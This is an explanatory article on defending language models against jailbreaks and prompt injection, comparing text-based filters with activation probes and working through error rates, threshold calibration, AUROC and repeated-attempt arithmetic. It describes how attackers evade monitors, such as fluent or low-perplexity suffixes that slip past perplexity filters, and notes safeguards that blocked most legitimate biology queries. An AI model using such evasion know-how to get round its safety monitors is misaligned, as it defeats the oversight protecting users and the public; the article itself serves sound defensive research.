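# Defending language models against crafted prompts: inspecting the text or inspecting the activations

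## Crafted prompts and the two places to catch them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these networks into chatbots and agents by training them to follow instructions but refuse some requests, such as for help with a nerve agent or with breaking into a hospital's computers. These refusals sometimes fail. A crafted prompt is an input, written by a person or found by a computer search, that makes a model do what its maker forbids.

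More refusal training, the obvious remedy for crafted prompts, has not been enough so far. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for adding a monitor that runs alongside the model and looks for misuse in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of work at Google DeepMind. A monitor can inspect the text, meaning the prompt and the answer, or the activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way from prompt to answer. This choice partly determines the resources a defence needs, who can install it and how an attacker gets round it.

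### One request, from text to numbers

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email about a meeting. Software first splits the request and the email, as a single input, into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so the vector for the word "it" can carry information about what "it" refers to. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

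The layers' output vectors are called activations (many papers call them hidden states), and $h_t^{(\ell)}$ denotes the vector at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested a detector on several small open models, including Google's Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector. For a 100-token request, this model computes 34 × 100 × 2,560 activation values, about 8.7 million, before the first word of the answer appears. It computes them with or without a detector, so, as Kramár and colleagues point out, a small detector that reads them adds very little computation.

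In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. A user's request and a stranger's email, for example, become one sequence of tokens. An application can put markers around the email, but the markers are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to treat the text between them only as data.

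### What people do to prompts

A jailbreak is a crafted prompt from the user that draws out content the model should refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey that sorts and tests earlier work), write it as a transformation. The attacker starts from a harmful request $P$ that the model $M$ refuses, applies some change $T$, and succeeds if

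$$\text{Judge}(M(T(P)),\, P) = \text{true},$$

that is, if a judge decides that the answer to the altered prompt fulfils the original request. The judge gets $P$ and not $T(P)$ because the alteration may have left the original intent unrecognisable.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently bypasses the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a domain. Universal jailbreaks matter more than most others because a single answer does not get anyone far with a weapon, but a strategy that works on many questions might.

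In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) define a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as a third party working against the user. For example, a third party might add a line to the meeting email that amounts to "[instruction to the assistant that has nothing to do with the summary]". An assistant that follows that line is doing a stranger's task instead of its user's. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection and use "direct" for a user who types instructions meant to override the application's own. Of the two, the indirect sense deserves a separate term because it changes what a detector has to find. "Forward this message to my colleague" is a legitimate instruction from the user but an attack in a stranger's email, so a detector that looks for harmful content would miss it.

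Crafted prompts also differ in form. An adversarial suffix is a computer-optimised string, often gibberish, that the attacker appends to a request, as in "[forbidden question] [twenty meaningless tokens]". A semantic attack works through its meaning, as in "[fluent story in which the forbidden question seems innocent]". Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, set two conditions for calling a jailbreak semantic. Its perplexity must lie in the range of ordinary writing, and it must contain no compact run of tokens whose removal would stop the attack from working. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a reference language model. A gibberish suffix fails both conditions, and many early defences relied on this to detect it.

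People don't always apply this definition correctly. Pratap and colleagues themselves group PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, with suffix attacks, whereas Xu and colleagues class it as working on whole prompts. A PAIR prompt that is fluent and has no detachable part meets both conditions for a semantic attack, even though a model wrote it.

### Where each defence sits on the path

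*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails, which are checks that leave the model itself unchanged. It sorts them by whether they act before, during or after the model's work. We can follow the email request through these three stages.

Before the model runs, a defence has only the incoming text to work with. A perplexity filter can score it, a text classifier (a separate model) can label it harmful or harmless, or a paraphraser can reword it. A prompt blocked at this stage needs no further computation. But the defender has to judge the prompt by its wording alone, with no evidence of what the model would do with it.

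After the model processes the prompt, a detector can read the activations at the last token, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens. The detector of Azov and colleagues does this to classify the prompt before the model begins its answer. A detector can also keep scoring each new token as the model generates the answer.

The third thing to inspect is the answer. A text classifier given only the answer can miss harmful content in coded wording that makes sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found such gaps in Anthropic's previous system and turned to an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It checks the answer in batches of tokens while the model is generating it, so it can stop an answer before it is complete.

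Wang and colleagues put all these positions into one formula. A guardrail takes some content $X$, which may be the prompt, the response or the model's internal features, and returns "allow" or "block". An attack succeeds only if the guardrail allows $X$ and the judge finds the resulting answer harmful. These two requirements can conflict, because a disguise that fools the guardrail may also spoil the prompt's effect on the model.

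Strictly speaking, a model's activations add no information to the text, since the model computes them from it, but they do show how this particular model represents it. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple classifier at every layer of three models that take images as well as text. They trained the classifiers on safe requests and openly harmful ones, but no jailbreaks. By the fourth layer, the classifiers distinguished safe from harmful requests with more than 90% accuracy. When the researchers then fed in jailbreaks, the average scores lay between those of safe and openly harmful requests, so the attacks had weakened the signal of harm without removing it. At any single layer, however, many jailbreaks overlapped with safe inputs, and the team needed a second stage to separate them.

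### Where to look, and what to look for

Papers and product descriptions often run two questions together. One is where the defence looks, at text or at activations. The other is what it has learned. An anomaly detector learns what normal inputs look like and flags whatever departs from them. A classifier learns from examples of bad inputs, usually alongside good ones, and flags whatever resembles the bad. The answers combine freely:

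| | Has learned what is normal (anomaly detection) | Has learned what is bad (classification) |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks at text** | Perplexity filter: flags text that is improbable to a reference model | Text classifier: flags prompts or answers that resemble harmful examples |
| **Looks at activations** | Outlier score: flags activations far from those of normal inputs | Probe: a small classifier that flags activations resembling those of harmful examples |

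All four produce a score and compare it with a threshold.

Keeping the questions apart guards against the common mistake of crediting activations for a result that may be due to training on harmful examples. Suppose a perplexity filter misses a batch of semantic attacks and a probe catches them. The probe reads activations, but it has also learned from harmful examples, and a text classifier trained on the same examples might have caught the batch too. A comparison meant to show the value of activations therefore has to stay within one column of the table.

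The columns also involve a trade-off, between anomaly detectors and classifiers. An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can catch one that nobody has seen before. But it detects unusual text rather than harmful text, so it can flag a harmless user who pastes in a log file or writes in a rare dialect, and miss a semantic attack, which may look ordinary. A classifier is trained to detect harm directly but depends on its examples. According to Liang and colleagues, earlier detectors trained on particular attacks were accurate on those attacks but generalised poorly, while detectors that used hand-made rules instead of attack data were less accurate.

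Real systems do not always stay in their cells. An outlier score in its plain form is easy to place: *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, to shorten the title of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), describes taking the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of activations over a trusted set of inputs and scoring a new activation $h$ by its Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)},$$

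which is distance from the average in units of normal variation. No bad example enters anywhere. The detector of Liang and colleagues is harder to place. Its layer-by-layer classifiers have learned from harmful requests, but its second stage learns only the pattern of scores that safe requests produce and flags departures from it. So it has examples of harm and none of attacks. "Has learned what is bad" can mean either, and when a developer says that a detector needed no attack data, it is worth asking which. Perplexity can change columns too. One detector from 2023 passes perplexity and prompt length to a classifier that has learned from known attacks, and at that point it is no longer an anomaly detector.

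Two well-known defences have no cell because they prevent attacks rather than detect them. Paraphrasing rewords every prompt in the hope of disabling any attack in it. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Paraphrasing acts on text and circuit breakers act on activations, but neither flags inputs as attacks, so a defender can't count their false alarms as with a detector. Their drawback is worse answers to harmless requests. *SoK*, a review of 272 studies by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), also separates detection from mitigation and classes paraphrasing as mitigation.

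### Who can install what

Security researchers usually use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe attackers, but Xu and colleagues use the terms for defenders. A black-box defender can access only the model's inputs and outputs, and can filter or change either. A white-box defender can also access the model's internals, and so can monitor its activations or retrain it.

In practice, a defender's access to the model determines which defenses it can use. A firm that builds a customer-service bot on somebody else's model through an API (an interface that takes text in and sends text back) is a black-box defender. It can put perplexity filters, paraphrasers and text classifiers around the model, but it cannot attach a probe, because the activations never leave the provider's machines. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) states that guardrails that use internal signals such as hidden states require white-box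 access to the model they protect. The model's owner has that access, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download) on their own hardware. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has put probes into the version of Gemini that the public uses.

As a compromise, the firm with the API contract could run a small open model on each incoming prompt and attach a probe to that model. The probe would then read how the small model represents the prompt, rather than how the model under attack does. For most purposes this setup is a text classifier, so it belongs in the top row of the table.

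### What the attacker can get at

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its activations and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the result. A black-box attacker can only send text and receive text. A grey-box attacker has something in between, but papers define the term differently. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), the grey-box attacker gets the probabilities of output tokens but no parameters or gradients. Nasr and colleagues call nearly the same position "black-box with logits". In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues used "grey-box" for an attacker who knows neither the model's parameters nor key parts of the defence. The token-probability definition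 is more useful because it separates access to the model from knowledge of the defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) also separates them, granting its attacker the model's weights, activations and gradients, and then, as a separate assumption, the defence's calibration data and thresholds.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) matches black-box attackers to commercial services such as ChatGPT and white-box attackers to open models such as Llama. This is roughly right, and most of the jailbreak methods that Xu and colleagues catalogue need only black-box access. But the division is not strict, because an attacker can develop a prompt with full access to an open model and then try it on a closed one. Vassilev and colleagues note that such prompts carry over.

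Researchers disagree about how much access a defender should assume an attacker has. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that robustness against white-box attackers was only an aspiration, and that defenders should concentrate on attackers who cannot access the parameters, since OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's secret. Nasr and colleagues follow the older custom in computer security and assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. The 2023 position describes most attackers well enough for a company that guards its own closed model, but it is a poor basis for trusting a defence, because designs leak and researchers publish them.

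If a company hosts an open-weight model for its customers, an attacker can study an identical copy of the model at leisure, but still has to fool the company's detector, which stays on the company's server. An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can leave the detector out.

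## Setting error targets before choosing a defence

A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold that the defender chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless users. Any realistic threshold will miss some attacks and raise some false alarms, so a defender should decide how many of each are tolerable before comparing detectors. The numbers that papers usually report first are a poor guide to this decision, because most of them give little information about rare attacks.

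### What to count

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags, and recall is the share of attacks that it catches. A detector that flags everything has 100% recall, so recall is useful only when reported with the false positive rate, as in "90% recall at a 1% false positive rate".

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. It measures the whole system, whereas recall measures only the detector. It can be much lower than the detector's miss rate because some attacks that get past the detector still fail to draw a harmful answer. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Kramár and colleagues count an attack only if it raises no alarm and the answer is at least as harmful as the one a Gemini model without safety training gives to the original request. Cunningham and colleagues mainly report how many high-risk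 vulnerabilities hired testers find per thousand queries. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each scoring at least half as high on a rubric as an unguarded model's answer. Their best system had 0.005 such vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which is not comparable to a 5% attack success rate from another paper.

On live traffic a company can't measure the false positive rate directly, because nobody has labelled millions of conversations as harmless or hostile. It can count how many queries its detector refuses, though. If a share $\pi$ of the traffic is hostile, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

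$$\text{refusal rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f.$$

When attacks are rare, the first term is close to zero, so the refusal rate on real traffic is a good estimate of the false positive rate, though usually slightly too high.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 1,000 of them hostile, and a detector catches 90% of the hostile ones. That makes 900 catches. The other 9,999,000 exchanges are harmless, and the number of false alarms depends on how many of these the detector flags:

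| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 15% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 47% |

The last column is precision, which in the same symbols equals $\pi r / (\pi r + (1-\pi) f)$. Raising recall barely improves precision, since even perfect recall would add only 100 catches to the 900. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% helps much more because it removes 95,000 false alarms.

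Whether low precision is a problem depends on what happens after an alarm. If a human analyst reviews each one, 5,900 alarms a day may be far too many. If an alarm only blocks an answer, 5,000 wrongly refused exchanges in 10 million may be acceptable, even though most alarms are false. In a cascade, where an alarm only passes the exchange to a detector that needs more compute, the first detector can flag several per cent of all traffic.

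### What AUROC leaves out

Papers often summarise a detector's performance with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Researchers compute it by sweeping the threshold from strictest to loosest, plotting recall against the false positive rate, and measuring the area under the curve. The result equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

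The AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and nobody would run a detector at most of those rates. If 1% of harmless inputs score above every attack and the other 99% score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.99, which looks excellent. But this detector catches no attacks at any false positive rate below 1%, and in the example above 1% is 100,000 exchanges a day.

Real detectors can come close to this. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals on four fairly old open models, against twelve families of published jailbreaks. On Llama-2, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for a family of suffix attacks, but it caught 11.4% of them when its threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate. A looser threshold, which raised the measured false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, caught them all, and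 a threshold set for 1% caught none. At that 1% setting, no internal detector on any model averaged more than 41.6% recall across the twelve families. The attacks had not been adapted to the detectors.

AUROC also looks more reassuring than it is because it doesn't depend on how much of the traffic is hostile. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that look for prompt injection in the record of an agent's actions. One had an AUROC of 0.879, and at its working threshold it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each attack it catches. On a test set made up half of attacks, its precision at the same threshold would be 80%. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations and found that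 attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, so the precision figures in such papers can't be carried over to a live service.

### Many tries at one target

All these rates are per attempt, and an attacker who fails can try again. If each try gets through independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, the probability that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, about 63%. If the defender lowers $p$ to 0.1%, that probability falls to 9.5%, and the attacker needs about 1,000 tries to get back to 63%.

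Real tries are not independent, mainly because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose the 1% average comes from one forbidden request in 100 that always gets through and 99 that never do. A hundred tries at each request would still succeed on only 1% of them. Less extreme mixtures fall between this result and the one for independent tries, so putting an average success rate into the formula overstates the effect of repetition. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)? (2025)* describes how the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries for any single problem, but can shrink much more slowly, as a power law, when averaged over problems of varying difficulty.

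Published figures for prompt injection fit this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for that Anthropic model from the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the tries had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. For the model's successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Independent tries would have brought the rate to practically 100% by the 200th. In a coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 tries.

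To estimate how often attacks succeed within 1,000 tries, a defender therefore has to measure more than one try per request. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make 100 tries at each request and fit a distribution to the success rates of the different requests. In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ tries falls roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means that many requests are close to unbreakable. Their predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a naive baseline. They also found that against one OpenAI model, an attack method that did worse than another on a single try had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking of attacks by single-try success may not hold over more tries.

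Attackers may also learn from their failures, which would raise their success rate above what the formula predicts. But they don't always. Kramár and colleagues let an attacking model see whether each earlier attempt had passed the monitor and worked, and over ten turns it did no better than if it had repeated its first turn. This result covers only one automated attacker, and a skilled person might use the feedback better.

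The same arithmetic applies to harmless users. If errors were independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm at a 1% false positive rate, and about a 5% chance at 0.05%. In practice, false alarms fall repeatedly on people whose ordinary work resembles what the detector looks for, and an average over all traffic can hide this. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes Vals AI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass flagged requests to a weaker model. When Vals AI counted those requests as failures, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

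### How companies choose a threshold

The simplest method starts from a tolerable false positive rate $\alpha$ and a set $C$ of harmless inputs. The defender scores them all and puts the threshold $\tau$ where only a share $\alpha$ of the scores lies above it:

$$\tau = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big),$$

where $s(x)$ is the detector's score for input $x$ and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile. Strict targets need a lot of data. At 0.1%, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts leaves a single prompt above the line, and one odd prompt can move the threshold a long way. With 100,000 prompts, about 100 lie above it and the estimate is fairly steady.

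Cunningham and colleagues used this kind of calibration for Anthropic's classifiers, setting thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between real users and ChatGPT. The source of the calibration prompts matters. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy set of written instructions, and then ran the detectors on prompts from real chatbot users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the model. An equally small set of real-user prompts gave a threshold that held up better, so the size of the calibration set was not the cause.

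Google DeepMind did not fix a false positive rate in advance. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on several datasets,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \text{error}_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary benign traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on benign look-alikes, such as a student's question about a famous data breach. Their reasons are that attacks are very rare (the paper has "true negatives", evidently a slip) and that a monitor should almost never flag ordinary prompts, whereas an occasional alarm on a look-alike is acceptable. The data they used for choosing thresholds contained no look-alikes, so at that stage the rule comes down to 50 against 5. One extra percentage point of false alarms has to buy more than ten points of recall. The weight of 2 matters only later, when they score the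 finished detectors.

These weights apply to rates, so the trade-off they imply between missed attacks and false alarms depends on how common attacks are. In the service with 1,000 attacks among 10 million exchanges, one percentage point of false alarms is about 100,000 interrupted users, and ten points of recall is 100 attacks. Treating these as equal means that one missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times rarer, the same weights would make a missed attack as bad as 10,000 false alarms. A defender who uses the weights without having Google's traffic therefore also accepts a judgement about harm that may not fit their service.

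Kramár and colleagues chose the weights partly by trial. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and misses became extremely frequent. For the probe they selected, the heavier weight on misses raised false alarms on ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7% and cut missed short attacks from 17% to 9%. The new weights also moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, from eighth place to first, even though it has no threshold to adjust and made exactly the same decisions under both schemes.

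Where a single success could be catastrophic, a company may accept far more false alarms. In *Redeploying Fable 5 (2026)*, Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a threshold set to catch requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. It went further for biology, launching the model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards (2026)*. An update in August 2026 cut the biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. At launch, the safeguards diverted requests in fewer than 5% of user sessions, according to an Anthropic figure cited by the website Tech Jack Solutions. This figure can't be compared directly with a refusal rate per query, because one session may contain dozens of queries.

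### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

If one detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless traffic, and another catches 85% and flags 0.1%, those figures don't show which is better, because lowering the first detector's false positive rate to 0.1% might leave it with 90% recall or with 10%. The defender has to set both to the same false positive rate and compare recall on the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues do this when they compare probes with text classifiers, setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

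The harmless traffic has to be the same too. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, a linear probe on Llama-2 caught 95.4% of attacks on average when its threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, and 70.5% when it was set for the same rate on real users' prompts. A paper could truthfully report either figure as recall at a nominal 5% false positive rate. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detector's results also depended on the mix of harmless cases. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all look-alikes.

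Systems calibrated to the same refusal rate on public data may refuse at different rates in production. Two of Anthropic's systems, both calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic, though they guarded different models and so may have had different users. A defender with its own traffic should therefore recalibrate every candidate on a sample of it. The defender should then check recall separately for each kind of attack, because a detector with good average recall can still miss almost all attacks of one kind.

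## Flagging improbable text with perplexity filters

In 2023, the best-known algorithmically generated attacks on chatbots ended in strings of gibberish. Perplexity filters can flag such strings by using a language model to measure how improbable the text is. The filters take almost no compute to run, but they are nearly useless against jailbreaks written in good English.

### How the score works

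A language model gives each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. If every token has probability 0.2, the perplexity is 5, as if the model were choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step.

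Now suppose a request has 40 tokens with probability 0.2 each, and an attacker appends a 20-token suffix whose tokens have probability 0.001. The surprisals are 1.61 and 6.91, so the whole prompt scores

$$\exp\left(\frac{40 \times 1.61 + 20 \times 6.91}{60}\right) \approx 29.$$

The suffix scores 1,000 by itself, but averaging over the whole prompt hides most of that, especially when the request is long. When the same suffix follows 400 ordinary tokens, the overall score is only about 6.4, and a threshold low enough to catch that would also flag a lot of normal prose.

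A windowed filter avoids the problem by cutting the prompt into short stretches, scoring each one and keeping the highest score. With ten-token windows, at least one window lies entirely inside a 20-token suffix, wherever the suffix starts, and scores 1,000. A 20-token window might straddle the boundary, and if half its tokens belong to the request, it scores only about 71. But if the windows are very short, one rare surname can greatly raise a window's score. A single token with a probability of one in a million raises the score of an otherwise ordinary five-token window from 5 to about 57, but that of a 20-token window only to about 9.

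Because a windowed filter keeps the highest score, a long document has more chances to cross the threshold, and the false positive rate tends to grow with the length of the input. A threshold set on short questions may therefore flag far too many pasted reports. Thresholds also don't carry over between reference models. A weak model assigns most text a higher perplexity than a strong one does, so a score of 1,000 can be unusually high for one model and ordinary for another.

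### Two filters from 2023

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They generated 1,407 prompts with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a published attack that computes suffixes using white-box access to an open model. Apart from those that still ended in the attack's placeholder string, all the prompts had a perplexity above 200, and nearly 90% were above 1,000.

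A filter based on perplexity alone would also flag some ordinary prompts. Among about 175,000 from seven sources, some scored ten times higher than the attacks, and many of these were very short. One odd word is enough to give a short text a high average, whereas a long text scores high only if it contains many improbable tokens. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier, built from decision trees, on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 suffix prompts in the test data, and the scores they report imply that false alarms on the roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts were close to zero. Those prompts came from the same seven sources as the training prompts, so the result is weak evidence about prompts from other sources. The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test data.

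Jain and colleagues had each of five open models compute the perplexity of its own incoming prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, and used ten-token windows for the windowed filter. The windowed filter caught every GCG attack on all five models, and the plain filter missed 1% of them on one model and none on the others.

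On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. With the Guanaco model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. In the previous section's example of a service with 10 million exchanges a day, a 6.3% rate would interrupt about 630,000 of them. Jain and colleagues called losing one harmless query in ten untenable. Some of these false positives probably occur because they set the threshold using AdvBench, whose English sentences are tidier than a lot of legitimate text.

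Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and tried to keep the suffix's perplexity low. This attacker got past the plain filter almost every time but past the windowed filter only about 20% of the time. When the attacker pushed harder for fluency, the attack worked no better than sending the harmful request on its own. Ten-token suffixes passed the windowed filter 32% of the time and 20-token ones 17%, so a defender can't choose the best window without knowing how long the attacker's suffix will be. Jain and colleagues attributed the attacker's difficulty to the weak search methods of the day and left open whether stronger ones would appear, which they later did.

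### Locating the odd stretch

A score for the whole prompt doesn't tell the defender which part is suspicious. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, label every token instead. Each token $i$ gets a label $c_i$, which is 0 for ordinary text and 1 for part of an attack, and the method chooses the labels that minimise

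$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\big[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i} + c_i \log p_{1}\big] \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |c_{i+1}-c_i| \;+\; \mu \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i .$$

Here $p_{0,i}$ is the token's probability under the reference model, and $p_1$ is its probability if drawn at random from all printable tokens. The term with $\lambda$ penalizes each switch between ordinary and suspicious text, and $\mu$ reflects how common the defender expects attacks to be. By default, $\lambda$ is 20 and $\mu$ is −1.

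With 50,000 printable tokens, labelling a token suspicious adds a penalty of about 9.8. Labelling it ordinary adds 13.8 if its probability is one in a million, so the suspicious label lowers the total by 4. If that token is a rare surname in the middle of a sentence, marking it would take two switches between labels, which add 40, so it stays ordinary. A suffix at the end of a prompt needs only one switch, which adds 20, so marking it lowers the total if it has at least six such tokens. An algorithm finds the best labelling in time proportional to the length of the prompt.

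The method assumes that attack tokens look random, so it can miss a moderately fluent suffix. The suffix in the earlier example has a probability of 0.001 per token as ordinary text, which is a negative log-probability of 6.9. That is less than 9.8, so with the default settings the method would leave the suffix unmarked however long it was.

Hu and colleagues correctly classified all 107 prompts with GCG suffixes and all 107 without, even with the smallest GPT-2, which needs less than a gigabyte of memory and runs on an ordinary processor. The method also marked at least 95% of the suffix tokens. But the clean prompts were plainly worded requests from the same source as the attacked ones. They included none of the short fragments and code snippets that had caused false alarms for Alon and Kamfonas, so the perfect score is weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

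Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, took on suffixes made to read more naturally. Their detector measures the model's entropy at each token, meaning how undecided the model is about what comes next. It expresses this as a standardised value $Z_t$, relative to the typical entropy over the system prompt (the fixed instructions that the operator puts before every conversation), and keeps a running total:

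$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t).$$

An alarm goes off when $W_t$ crosses a threshold. If an odd token is isolated, the ordinary tokens after it bring $W_t$ back towards zero. A suffix that raises the entropy only slightly over many consecutive tokens keeps increasing $W_t$, even if no single window would stand out.

To make the test hard, Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 suffix prompts from five attacks, some designed for fluency, and chose 1,012 harmless prompts so that the two sets had similar perplexities. This made whole-prompt perplexity no better than guessing. Across six open models, the best windowed filter had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.91, and the running total between 0.82 and 0.91. The advantage came from accumulation rather than the use of entropy, since on Llama-2-7B a running total of plain surprisal scored 0.92, against 0.88 for the version using entropy.

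The running total was also better at locating the suffix. On Llama-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts it flagged triggered it only inside a suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed filters. The other 20% were harmless prompts. Together with the published precision and recall, this implies that the detector flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless set at that threshold. The set was deliberately difficult, and normal traffic would produce fewer false alarms, but this rate is far above the 0.1% that Anthropic aimed for with its classifiers.

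### The contest over fluency

People who write jailbreaks by hand never had to adapt to perplexity filters, because their prompts were already fluent. Alon and Kamfonas examined 79 such prompts and found perplexities similar to those of regular text. Three years later, in an audit by Pratap and colleagues, a perplexity filter still flagged none of the semantic attacks in 3,000 records at any of five thresholds.

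A perplexity filter adds fluency as a constraint on the search for a computed attack. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different 20-token suffixes. If only 100 tokens are plausible at each position, about $10^{40}$ remain. The constraint makes it harder to find suffixes that also defeat the model's training, but the remaining space is so large that the filter would probably slow the search without ending it.

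How much a perplexity filter slows the search for a working attack varies a lot with the target. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) studied attacks on software that decides whether a query goes to a cheap or an expensive model. A filter caught 97% of the attacks at first. Once the attackers aimed for low perplexity, it caught none, and the attacks worked about as well as before. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) studied prompts that make a model write at excessive length. A filter set for a 1% false positive rate on real users' prompts flagged every gibberish attack and two thirds of the fluent ones. Neither kind of attack tries to overcome a refusal, and jailbreaking a model trained to refuse may well be harder.

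The best measurement for jailbreaks comes from Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker may do, and theirs allows any prompt that passes a fixed test of naturalness. The test uses no neural network. The team counted pairs of adjacent tokens (bigrams) in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts, and estimated the probability of a token from the one before it:

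$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

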